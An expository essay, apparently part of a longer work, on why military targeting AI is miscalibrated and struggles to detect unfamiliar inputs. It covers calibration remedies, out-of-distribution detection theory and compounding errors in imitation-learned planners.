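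A US Air Force experiment produced a much larger gap. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. An experimental target recognition program had performed well in perfect conditions. In the first round, the program had to find a single surface-to-surface missile using data from a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. In the second, it had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor that viewed them from almost directly above.

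On the new data, Simpson said, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Simpson called it "confidently wrong". The 90 per cent is therefore the program's own confidence, and not, as the headline might suggest, a success rate that anyone had measured. The calibration gap is

0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65

or 65 percentage points. If every detection had a confidence near 0.90, they would all fall into one bin and the ECE would also be 65 points. Someone who took the scores at face value would expect 10 false detections in 100 and get 75.

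These are rough figures from a talk. Simpson did not say how many trials were run, and the sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle. But a gap of 65 points is too large for rounding to explain.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets. More varied data would probably have helped. But as Defense One points out, militaries often have plenty of overhead imagery and very little from other angles, and Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. Developers therefore increasingly add artificial images generated from real ones. These can improve accuracy at the angles they cover, but they don't guarantee that the system will be less confident at angles they don't cover.

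### More confident further out

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network eventually becomes more confident rather than less as inputs get stranger.

ReLU networks are built from units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given input, and the number of on-off combinations is finite. Inputs that produce the same combination form a region, and within a region each label's score is a straight-line function of the input.

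Multiplying all the numbers in an input by a growing factor α moves the input outwards along a straight line. The regions have flat sides and no dents, so the line can't leave a region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, every label's score changes at a constant rate. Unless two labels tie for the fastest rate, one label's score pulls ahead of the rest, and its lead grows in proportion to α.

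Softmax then turns the growing lead into near certainty. With two labels, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−lead)). If the lead is 0.5 × α, confidence is 73 per cent at α = 2, 99.3 per cent at α = 10 and 99.995 per cent at α = 20. As α grows, confidence approaches 100 per cent for almost every starting direction.

The proof shows that nothing in the design of these networks automatically lowers confidence on strange inputs. It doesn't apply directly to photographs, because a pixel has a maximum brightness, so no picture can be arbitrarily far away. A harvester in a field isn't far away in this sense either, since its pixel values are ordinary.

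The experiments by Hein and colleagues are closer to practice. A network trained on ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and frogs, had an average confidence of 95 per cent on test pictures of those objects. Its average confidence was 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers and 83 per cent on smoothed random noise, although none of its ten labels could be right for either.

The researchers then trained a network to have low confidence on noise, including noise deliberately altered to raise its confidence. Its average confidence fell to 10 per cent on noise, the lowest possible with ten labels, and to 26 per cent on house numbers, but stayed at 76 per cent on photographs of other kinds of objects and animals. This last result is discouraging for a weapon, which is more likely to encounter an unfamiliar vehicle than random noise.

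Not every kind of classifier becomes overconfident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues also prove that in an older design, which scores inputs by their distance from stored points, confidence becomes more evenly spread across the labels as that distance grows. They left finding ordinary neural networks with the same property as an open problem.

### Noise and ignorance

A low confidence score can have two different causes. At a distance of several kilometres, a truck and a tank may both appear as the same smudge of a dozen pixels. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or noise in the data. Training on more images like these would not remove it, though flying closer might. The harvester is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and here more or better data could help. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon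 Control*, describes this as the model developer's lack of knowledge, which reflects the fact that people choose what data to collect.

Softmax gives a single set of percentages that does not show why the network is uncertain. Fifty per cent truck and 50 per cent tank might mean a blurred view of a familiar vehicle or a clear view of an unfamiliar one. Worse, an unfamiliar input may not lower the score at all, as the Hein experiments showed. Cummings gives the example of a drone that labels a truck a tank with high confidence and calls this a very common problem in computer vision.

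One way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several networks and compare their answers. If five networks each give 50 per cent truck and 50 per cent tank, they agree that the picture is ambiguous. If some are nearly certain of a truck and the others nearly certain of a tank, the average may also be close to 50–50, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. However, Cummings cites work that found the two kinds hard to separate in neural networks. Networks trained on the same photographs may also share a shortcut. Five detectors that all learned to identify tanks by churned mud would agree that a tractor on a muddy firing range was a tank.

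### Three remedies and their assumptions

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the scores by one number, T, before applying softmax, and choose the T that gives the best probabilities on held-back examples. With T = 2, the harvester's scores become 1, 0.25, 2 and −0.5, and the confidence in "tank" falls from 85 to 62 per cent. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points.

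Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, held-back and test examples come from the same distribution. If the Air Force had chosen T using oblique views, on which the program did well, T would not have reflected how the program performed on views from above. When a detector has only two labels, "missile" and "no missile", its confidence in the one it picks is always at least 50 per cent, so no temperature could lower it to match an accuracy of 25 per cent. The Hein proof also still applies after scaling, because dividing an ever-growing lead by a fixed number only delays the approach to 100 per cent.

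Ensembles are the second remedy. Engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and average their probabilities, which makes the result less confident where the copies disagree. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested ensembles and other methods on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Calibration got worse with every method as the distortions grew stronger, but least with ensembles. On ImageNet, the ECE for the worst quarter of the distortions was at least 16.4 points for a single network, 12.9 after temperature scaling and 5.3 for an ensemble of ten.

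An ensemble of five copies gave most of the benefit, but it needs about five times the computation of a single model, which is a serious burden on a small drone. Ensembles also did less well when the right answer was missing from the list of possible answers. In a test by Ovadia and colleagues that mixed ten known classes of bacteria with 60 unknown ones, even the best method was right less than 65 per cent of the time when its confidence was 90 per cent or more.

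Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, such as {truck, tank}, that is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 99 per cent. To set it up, engineers take 999 held-back pictures and calculate an error score for each, such as one minus the probability the network gave the right label. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the 990th as a cut-off. For a new picture, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

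This works if the new picture and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The number for the new picture's right label is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 99 per cent chance of falling in the first 990. This holds even if the network is poorly calibrated or bad at the task, though a bad network produces large sets of labels.

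But exchangeability fails under the kinds of shift that matter here. Pictures from a new angle tend to have higher numbers than the old ones, and the right label then falls outside the set more than 1 per cent of the time, with no limit on how much more. Statisticians can correct for some shifts, but only if they know how the distribution changed, which rules out any shift that nobody has noticed. And no set can contain "harvester" if the system has no such label.

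Even if the pictures are exchangeable, the guarantee limits the error rate across all sets, not among the sets that trigger an attack. It allows about ten wrong sets in 1,000. If only 20 of those 1,000 sets contain "tank" and nothing else, and all ten wrong sets are among them, half of the resulting attacks would be mistakes.

### Better models, mixed results

However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image models were underconfident on familiar photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 per cent of the time, but its confidence was too low, which gave it an ECE of 9.4 points. On the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, ECE fell by 2 to 4 points for the recent models and rose by 2 to 5 points for older ones.

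This is good news, but partly because two errors cancelled out. The models were underconfident, and on the harder pictures their accuracy dropped closer to their confidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence. When Hekler and colleagues applied it to a model called EVA, the model's ECE on the most severe distortions rose by 3.4 points. The general pattern held less clearly for medical images, where the type of network mattered more than how recent it was.

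In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks to study shifts that occur naturally, such as a new hospital scanner or photographs from another region. Models that started from a large pre-trained network were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of these pre-trained models were the best calibrated.

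For single models, adding about one unrelated picture for every ten ordinary examples used to choose the temperature improved calibration under shift. Photographs of textures helped even for medical scans. With temperature scaling, the added pictures probably work by making the model less confident about everything, which would explain why they often made calibration worse on familiar images.

The results for satellite and aerial images are less encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pre-trained networks on such images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. Average accuracy fell from 84 per cent on clear images to 34 per cent under moderate cloud and 15 per cent when cloud covered the whole scene. Networks will inevitably lose accuracy when thick cloud hides the scene, but their confidence should fall too. Instead, their average calibration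 errors under full cloud ranged from 32 to 82 points.

Under moderate cloud, networks pre-trained on satellite and aerial imagery were worse calibrated than networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs, with an ECE of 40 points compared with 24. Temperature scaling left both figures almost unchanged. A buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing the network with the best calibration on clear images, because the rankings on clear and cloudy images were almost unrelated.

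Ensembles helped only a little, but the test was weak. Lehmann and colleagues kept each pre-trained network fixed and trained five small final layers on top of it, so all five members used the same internal description of the image. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained networks, whose predictions can differ in more useful ways. They also retrained the pre-trained networks themselves for each task. The 2026 result may therefore understate how well a carefully built system would perform. It is probably a fair warning about the more common practice of putting a small classifier on top of someone else's network, which takes less computing.

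### When to hold fire

A calibrated confidence score would give a simple rule for abstention, which means declining to act when confidence is too low. Let G be what a right strike gains, L what a wrong one costs and p the chance that the strike is right. If holding fire counts as zero, a strike is worth making on average only when

pG − (1 − p)L > 0

which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L)

If a wrong strike does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, then L = 99G, and the weapon should attack only when its confidence is above the threshold of 0.99. At exactly 0.99, a hundred strikes bring 99 gains of G and one loss of 99G, so they break even.

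Now let the stated confidence be 0.99 while the real accuracy is 0.25, the figure from the Air Force test. A hundred strikes bring 25 gains and 75 losses of 99 each:

25 − 75 × 99 = −7,400

The software has followed the rule perfectly, and the average strike has done 74 times as much harm as a correct strike would do good. The Air Force program's overall confidence was 0.90, so this rule might have stopped many of its attacks, depending on how many individual detections scored above 0.99. A strict threshold therefore gives some protection against moderate overconfidence.

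The rule can also fail when only the mix of traffic changes. Suppose a score of 0.99 is correct on a test set with equal numbers of military and civilian trucks. On a road where one truck in a hundred is military, the true chance that a truck with that score is military is 50 per cent, because the picture's odds of 99 to 1 in favour cancel the road's odds of 99 to 1 against. Engineers can correct this with one multiplication, but only if they know how common military trucks are on that road.

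Holding fire can also lead to losses. Suppose a ship loses C if its defences do not fire at a contact that is an incoming missile. Holding fire is then worth −pC on average instead of zero, and the threshold drops to L/(G + L + C). With G = 1, L = 99 and C = 98, it is 0.50. This is a reasonable argument for letting defensive weapons fire on weaker evidence, but a confidence score that is wrong by 65 points could still fall on the wrong side of the lower threshold.

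Raising the confidence threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by discarding the 10 per cent of answers with the lowest confidence. On clear images, accuracy on the remaining answers improved. As the distortions grew stronger, the benefit shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident networks discarding those answers slightly reduced accuracy. The researchers suggest using another signal to decide when a network should abstain, such as how far its internal activity differs from the activity its training images produced.

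## Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

Engineers use several signals for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of deciding whether an input is out-of-distribution. One is the distance between a network's internal activity on a new picture and its activity on the training pictures. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the name in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

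Open-set recognition is narrower than OOD detection. The system has a fixed list of categories and must reject any object that belongs to none of them. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) described this as an unsolved problem for deep networks. If a drone's training pictures were all taken in summer, a tank in snow is an OOD input, but an open-set recogniser should still accept it as a tank. It should reject a combine harvester in any season if harvesters are not on its list. Researchers often use the two terms loosely, and most of their experiments involve new categories.

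Both tasks differ from spotting low confidence. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) lists four situations in which a classifier may fail: the input's features are ambiguous, the training labels for similar inputs are noisy, there are few similar training examples, or the object's class was missing from training. The distant smudge that could be a truck or a tank is ambiguous but familiar, while the harvester is unfamiliar even when the classifier is confident.

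### Scores and thresholds

The usual methods give each input a single score, which should be high for familiar inputs, and raise an alarm when it falls below a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95 per cent of held-back familiar inputs pass, then count how many unfamiliar inputs also pass. They also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent, and a perfect detector scores 100 per cent.

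Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's top softmax probability as the score. This can work even when the probabilities are far too high, because only their order matters. If known vehicles nearly always get 99 per cent, a threshold of 90 per cent will flag a harvester that gets 85. One of their networks, which read handwritten digits, gave random noise an average top probability of 91 per cent, yet the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 90 per cent. The method did much worse on unfamiliar inputs that resembled the training data. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for telling blog posts from newspaper text was only 61 per cent.

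Softmax discards the overall level of a network's raw scores, and Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a measure that keeps it:

energy = −ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector uses the negative energy as its score. The harvester's raw scores of 2, 0.5, 4 and −1 give a negative energy of 4.16, and lowering each of them by 10 points reduces it to −5.84. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, the top probability was 1.00 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

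Across six collections of unfamiliar pictures, the energy score cut the share that were mistaken for familiar ones from 51 to 33 per cent. The average AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC fell on pictures of textures.

Distance-based methods use the network's internal features, usually the few hundred or few thousand numbers in the layer just before the raw scores. Engineers run the training pictures through the network, record these features as a list z for each picture, and calculate the average list μ_k for every class k. They also calculate a table Σ of how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new picture, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class k is

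(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

If the features vary independently, this means measuring how many standard deviations each one lies from the class average, squaring those numbers and adding them up. An object two standard deviations from the average tank on each of two features has a squared distance of 4 + 4 = 8. The detector raises an alarm if even the nearest class is too far away.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) compared this method with top probability and with the highest raw score. The highest raw score behaves much like negative energy (for the harvester, the raw score is 4 and the negative energy is 4.16). The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

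| Known and new classes | Top probability | Highest raw score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 6 known and 4 new | 87.8 | 88.3 | 59.7 |
| Small photographs, 10 known and 10 new | 72.6 | 75.7 | 54.0 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 new, easy | 78.5 | 81.8 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 known and 1,000 new, hard | 71.8 | 73.2 | 51.5 |

On the hard ImageNet test, even the best of the three scores rated the new object as more familiar than the known one in more than a quarter of pairs.

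### When foreign pictures look more likely

A generative model seems better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it learns P(x), how likely each input is, instead of which label fits it. Engineers could then have the system reject any picture that the model rates as unlikely.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using a model's likelihood estimates to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. Three types of model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than the photographs. One model needed an average of 3.39 bits per pixel value to encode its training pictures but only 2.39 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, that difference makes a typical house number about 2³⁰⁶⁰ times more likely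 than a typical training picture. A model trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as more likely.

A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. That sequence is about 10⁷⁰ times more likely than any particular sequence with 600 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Images of house numbers may be a little like the run of heads. For a simplified type of model, Nalisnick and colleagues partly explained the effect by how much pixel values vary in each collection of images.

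Better generative models do not necessarily solve this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar values cluster around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives low likelihoods on both sides of 0 and has an AUROC of 86 per cent. A deliberately wrong model, centred far below 0, gives lower likelihoods to higher values and reaches 92 per cent. The best way to score inputs depends on where the unfamiliar ones lie, which cannot be learned from the familiar data alone.

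### No examples of the unimagined

The National Academies call the idea of collecting novel inputs "paradoxical", because engineers usually train on any they collect, which makes them no longer novel. Engineers can vary the features they think of, such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles, and hold back some of the resulting inputs for testing. But the measured error rate is valid only if future novel inputs resemble the held-back ones, and nobody can check that before the system is in use.

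Mathematicians have studied whether a cleverer training method could get round this. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that under broad conditions it could not, and they extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if some training method satisfies

expected error after n familiar examples − lowest achievable error ≤ ε(n)

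where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must hold for every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

If familiar inputs can be paired with any kind of unfamiliar ones, detection is unlearnable for any family of detectors that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. This is because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose a distant smudge may be a truck, which is familiar, or a harvester, which is not. The best detector accepts smudges if 10 per cent of those seen in use are harvesters, and rejects them if 90 per cent are. The training data contain only the trucks, so they are identical in both cases. Any method will therefore produce the same detector for both, and that detector must do badly in at least one.

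Fang and colleagues then assumed that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Detection is still unlearnable when three conditions hold together:

- For every possible input, the family contains some detector that would reject it.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest set of inputs on which its detectors can produce every pattern of accepting and rejecting.
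- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector in the family can accept.

Ordinary neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but this offers little reassurance because the number of possible high-definition frames, with 256 brightness levels per color channel, has about 15 million digits.

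Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, dropped the limit on the detectors' flexibility and let the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Separation alone was still not enough, but it is enough if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are at least a known distance apart. The detector can then accept any input less than that distance from a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as examples accumulate.

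The number of examples needed may be impractically large, though. If familiar inputs filled a ten-dimensional cube ten times as wide as the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, covering it would take nearly four billion examples. A weapon's designers also have no obvious way to know the gap between the vehicles in their data and a vehicle they have never seen.

These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every kind of novelty, but they do not show that a particular detector will miss a particular harvester. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some realistic cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

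### Missing features

Detectors based on raw scores often work, and Dietterich and Guyer hypothesise that this is because they respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. They call this the familiarity hypothesis. A network that has learned to recognise tanks may have features for tracks, turrets and gun barrels. A harvester activates few of them, so its raw scores are low, even though the network may have no feature for the harvester's rotating reel.

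In one network, pictures of known objects strongly activated about ten features on average, and pictures of new objects only six. Blurring the main object in photographs showed which features depended on it. Across 857 pictures of new objects, nearly all the variation in the alarm score came from features that normally respond to a known object and raise its score.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. The first was that the highest raw score would beat Mahalanobis distance, as it did in the table. The second was that hiding part of a known object would make it look unfamiliar. When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 67 to 54 per cent. The third was that training on extra categories would help, and adding 80 of them raised the AUROC from 76 to 89 per cent. This is weaker support, because almost any theory would predict that a network with richer features makes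 a better detector.

If the hypothesis is right, a detector may flag a tank under a camouflage net but miss a bus parked beside an uncovered tank, because the uncovered tank activates all the expected features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding each object first and scoring it separately, but that works only if the object finder picks out the bus. They also predict that an attacker could easily alter a picture of a new object to raise one of its raw scores and hide it from the detector.

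New objects that share features with known ones are even harder to recognize as unfamiliar. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to mistake such objects for known categories with high confidence. Civilian tracked vehicles could pose this problem for a tank detector.

### Measuring something else

Li and colleagues argue that using distance or confidence scores to detect unfamiliar inputs is misconceived, because neither measures whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data. A distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. A network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may confidently call the dog a truck.

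Experiments by Li and colleagues show that detectors can mistake familiar pictures for unfamiliar ones and unfamiliar pictures for familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects that could each be the correct label, so the classifier is unsure about them even though they are familiar. When the researchers compared these photographs with pictures of new categories, the AUROC was only about 60 per cent, where 50 per cent is guessing. Detection was close to guessing for pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category. The researchers also tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar pictures as familiar. On average, the models also accepted more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

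Common remedies helped only in some cases. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and gave it a third label, "unseen", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It then recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated pictures. In their test, it improved detection of most new categories but cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on pictures of known objects whose appearance had changed. A drone whose classifier was trained this way might be better at rejecting harvesters but worse at recognising tanks in snow.

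Li and colleagues are right that these scores are proxies, but a proxy can be useful, as a smoke detector is for detecting fire. The theorems also suggest that no method can answer Li and colleagues' preferred question for every possible novelty, so a proxy should be judged by how well it detects the novelties a system is likely to meet. By that standard, accepting 60 per cent of unfamiliar pictures as familiar is a poor result.

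### The case for large pretrained models

The most promising detectors build on large networks trained on a far wider range of pictures than the task requires. A targeting system may have only four labels, but a network that has learned from much of the web probably has features for farm machinery, so it can represent the harvester even though the targeting system has never encountered one. Dietterich and Guyer's gain from 80 extra categories shows the same effect on a small scale, and Li and colleagues agree that training on more varied data generally improves detection.

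To see how well detection could work, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures using the features of both, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was still more than five points below 100 on new categories similar to the ImageNet ones. They call the shortfall irreducible, but the classifier could only draw a straight boundary, and a more flexible classifier might do better.

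This is also the most encouraging result for detection, because it shows that a large model's features hold most of the information needed. The detectors that engineers can actually build do clearly worse, and much of the gap comes from features that are irrelevant to the difference at hand. Selecting the relevant features improved Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average in four smaller networks. But Li and colleagues needed unfamiliar pictures to make that selection, and in one of those networks, the features that worked best for one collection of pictures made detection worse on others. The method could therefore help a military that knows roughly which civilian vehicles to expect, but it could make detection worse when something unexpected appears.

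### One unfamiliar frame in a thousand

Even a detector much better than these would raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar scenes were rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the detector catches 95 per cent of those, and 5 per cent of normal frames also raise an alarm. In a million frames:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unfamiliar frames | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 normal frames | 49,950 | 949,050 |

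Fewer than 2 per cent of the 50,900 alarms are real. At 30 frames a second, a million frames is a little over nine hours of video, so there is a false alarm about every two thirds of a second. With a catch rate of 40 per cent, slightly better than the average in Li and colleagues' test, the detector would raise just as many false alarms while catching only 400 unfamiliar frames and missing 600.

Published results can hide this problem. According to *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), test sets for open-set recognition typically contain equal numbers of familiar and novel pictures. On such a set, 95 per cent of this detector's alarms would be correct. The AUROC does not change with the proportion of novel pictures. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that it is not ideal when one kind of input is much more common than the other, and reported a second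 measure for that reason.

Engineers can reduce the false alarms by combining frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false ones from 49,950 to about 125 and still catch 86 per cent of unfamiliar scenes that last three frames. But errors tend to recur from frame to frame, so the false alarms would come in clusters, which makes them less disruptive than 49,950 separate alarms but harder to filter out.

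A stricter alarm threshold also reduces false alarms, but it misses more unfamiliar inputs. For half of the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, fewer than one in 1,000 normal frames could trigger one. The acceptable rate depends on what an alarm sets off, since a drone can remain useful with far more second looks than aborted missions.

### Predicting failure instead of novelty

Unfamiliarity matters mainly because it makes mistakes more likely, so some researchers try to predict the mistakes directly. This avoids part of Li and colleagues' objection, because the system should flag a familiar kind of picture that is hard to interpret but need not flag a new background that does not affect the answer.

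Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, built such a system for a small drone that flew through forest. The drone's perception software used a single forward camera to estimate the distance to each tree, and its planning software then chose among 78 short flight paths. A separate network took in the raw video and predicted how badly the perception software would do.

To train the network, they needed to know when the perception software was wrong. They mounted a pair of stereo cameras, which measured distances more reliably, beside the single camera and recorded 60,000 images in summer and winter. For each image, they calculated the fraction of flight paths that the single-camera software had correctly judged safe or unsafe, treating the stereo result as correct. The network learned to predict a failure score between 0 and 1 from the picture and the motion between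 frames. When the score went above 0.5, the drone moved sideways or vertically for up to three seconds to get a better view.

With this addition, the drone flew an average of more than 1,000 metres before a pilot had to step in, or about 11 minutes at its speed of 1.5 metres a second. The improvement was largest where the trees were densest. The predicted failure scores also identified the images with the largest errors better than the perception software's own uncertainty estimates did. Daftry and colleagues suggest that a system's own estimates capture only some of the ways it can fail. Their network needs only the raw video, so it can raise an alarm before the perception software finishes.

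The flight results don't show how much of the gain came from good predictions. The sideways movements give the software new views and might have helped even at random moments, but Daftry and colleagues did not test this. The drone also flew in the kind of forest where they had collected the training data. They report that the network flagged open ground, which was new to it, but they had no stereo measurements on those flights to check whether the perception software was failing.

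A failure predictor is also a trained network, with its own training distribution. It learns from the perception software's past mistakes, so it should be best at predicting similar ones, such as those caused by glare or a sudden turn. In an unfamiliar situation, it can make a wrong prediction with high confidence.

It also needs a reliable record of past mistakes. Daftry and colleagues could get one automatically, because a second pair of cameras can measure the distance to a tree. Extra cameras cannot establish whether the people in a truck were fighters, so for a targeting system someone would have to investigate each case afterwards, and a strike may leave little to examine.

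## Why planning breaks down when events depart from training

A drone's planning software can choose a bad action even when every truck and harvester is correctly labelled. Many planners learn from examples, much as classifiers do. In imitation learning, engineers record an expert driving a car or guiding a robot arm, then train a network to produce the expert's action for each view. But unlike a classifier's labels, a planner's actions affect its next input. If it steers a car slightly too far left, the next camera view is from slightly too far left.

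### How small mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a planner has an error rate of ε in the situations the expert visited, and then acts alone for T steps. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. Because mistakes do affect later steps, the guarantee is much weaker:

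expected mistakes ≤ T²ε

If errors did not compound, a planner with an error rate of 0.001 per step would make an average of 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps. When errors compound, the bound shows that the average can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10.

The extra factor of T arises because one early mistake can take the planner somewhere the expert never went and lead to mistakes on every later step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that the planner goes wrong on the first step in one run out of ten and makes no other mistakes. If it never recovers from that first mistake, each of those runs contains 100 mistakes, and the average over all runs is 10. If the risk is instead spread evenly over the steps, and the planner still never recovers, the average is about 4.9.

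At five decisions a second, 100 steps take 20 seconds. After 1,000 steps, or a little over three minutes, the bound reaches 1,000 errors, so it no longer guarantees that any step is right.

This is a worst case, and many planners do far better. A car that drifts from the middle of its lane does little harm if it steers back. But the planner has to learn to steer back, and good drivers rarely drift, so recordings of them contain few examples.

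Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting those examples on purpose. Engineers let the half-trained planner act and record where it ends up. The expert then gives the right action for each of those situations, and the engineers add the answers to the data, retrain the planner and repeat. The method is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Leaving out a term that shrinks with more rounds of training, the bound becomes

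expected extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

Here ε is the error rate in situations that the planner itself reaches, and u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover with a loss of five steps, the bound for 100 steps is 0.5 instead of 10.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game whose track floats in space. A program that learned only from a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike. A program trained with 15 rounds of corrections never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a program that imitated it often got stuck when it was right up against one. With corrections, the program learned to get free.

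Corrections take a lot of work, because an expert has to judge many situations that a bad planner got into. With a real vehicle, someone also has to let the bad planner get into them. The new data cover the results of the planner's own mistakes during training, but not things that other people do for the first time once the planner is in use. A driver can correct a steering error within seconds, but if a mistake can't be undone, as with a missile strike, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

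### Copying the wrong cause

A recording contains the expert's actions but not the reasons for them. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), someone teaches a robot to make coffee, and the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every demonstration but fails once somebody moves the bowl. This is a shortcut, like the tank detector's use of mud. Imitation learning researchers call it causal confusion, and *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes it as a fundamental problem.

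A well-known case is the inertia problem in self-driving cars. Suppose a recorded driver waits 30 seconds at each red light, and the recording has ten frames a second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the right action is to stay stopped. A network that receives the car's speed as an input can learn that a stopped car stays stopped and ignore the traffic light. It would be wrong on only one in 300 of these recorded frames, but on the road it would stop at its first red light and never start again.

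*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a related problem. A network given several recent frames can infer the expert's previous action and repeat it. This usually gives the right answer, because most actions last much longer than one frame.

As with other shortcuts, more recordings of the same kind don't help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot controller that could reproduce part of the right answer exactly by copying its own input. This shortcut solved the training problem perfectly, and "no amount of data removes" it.

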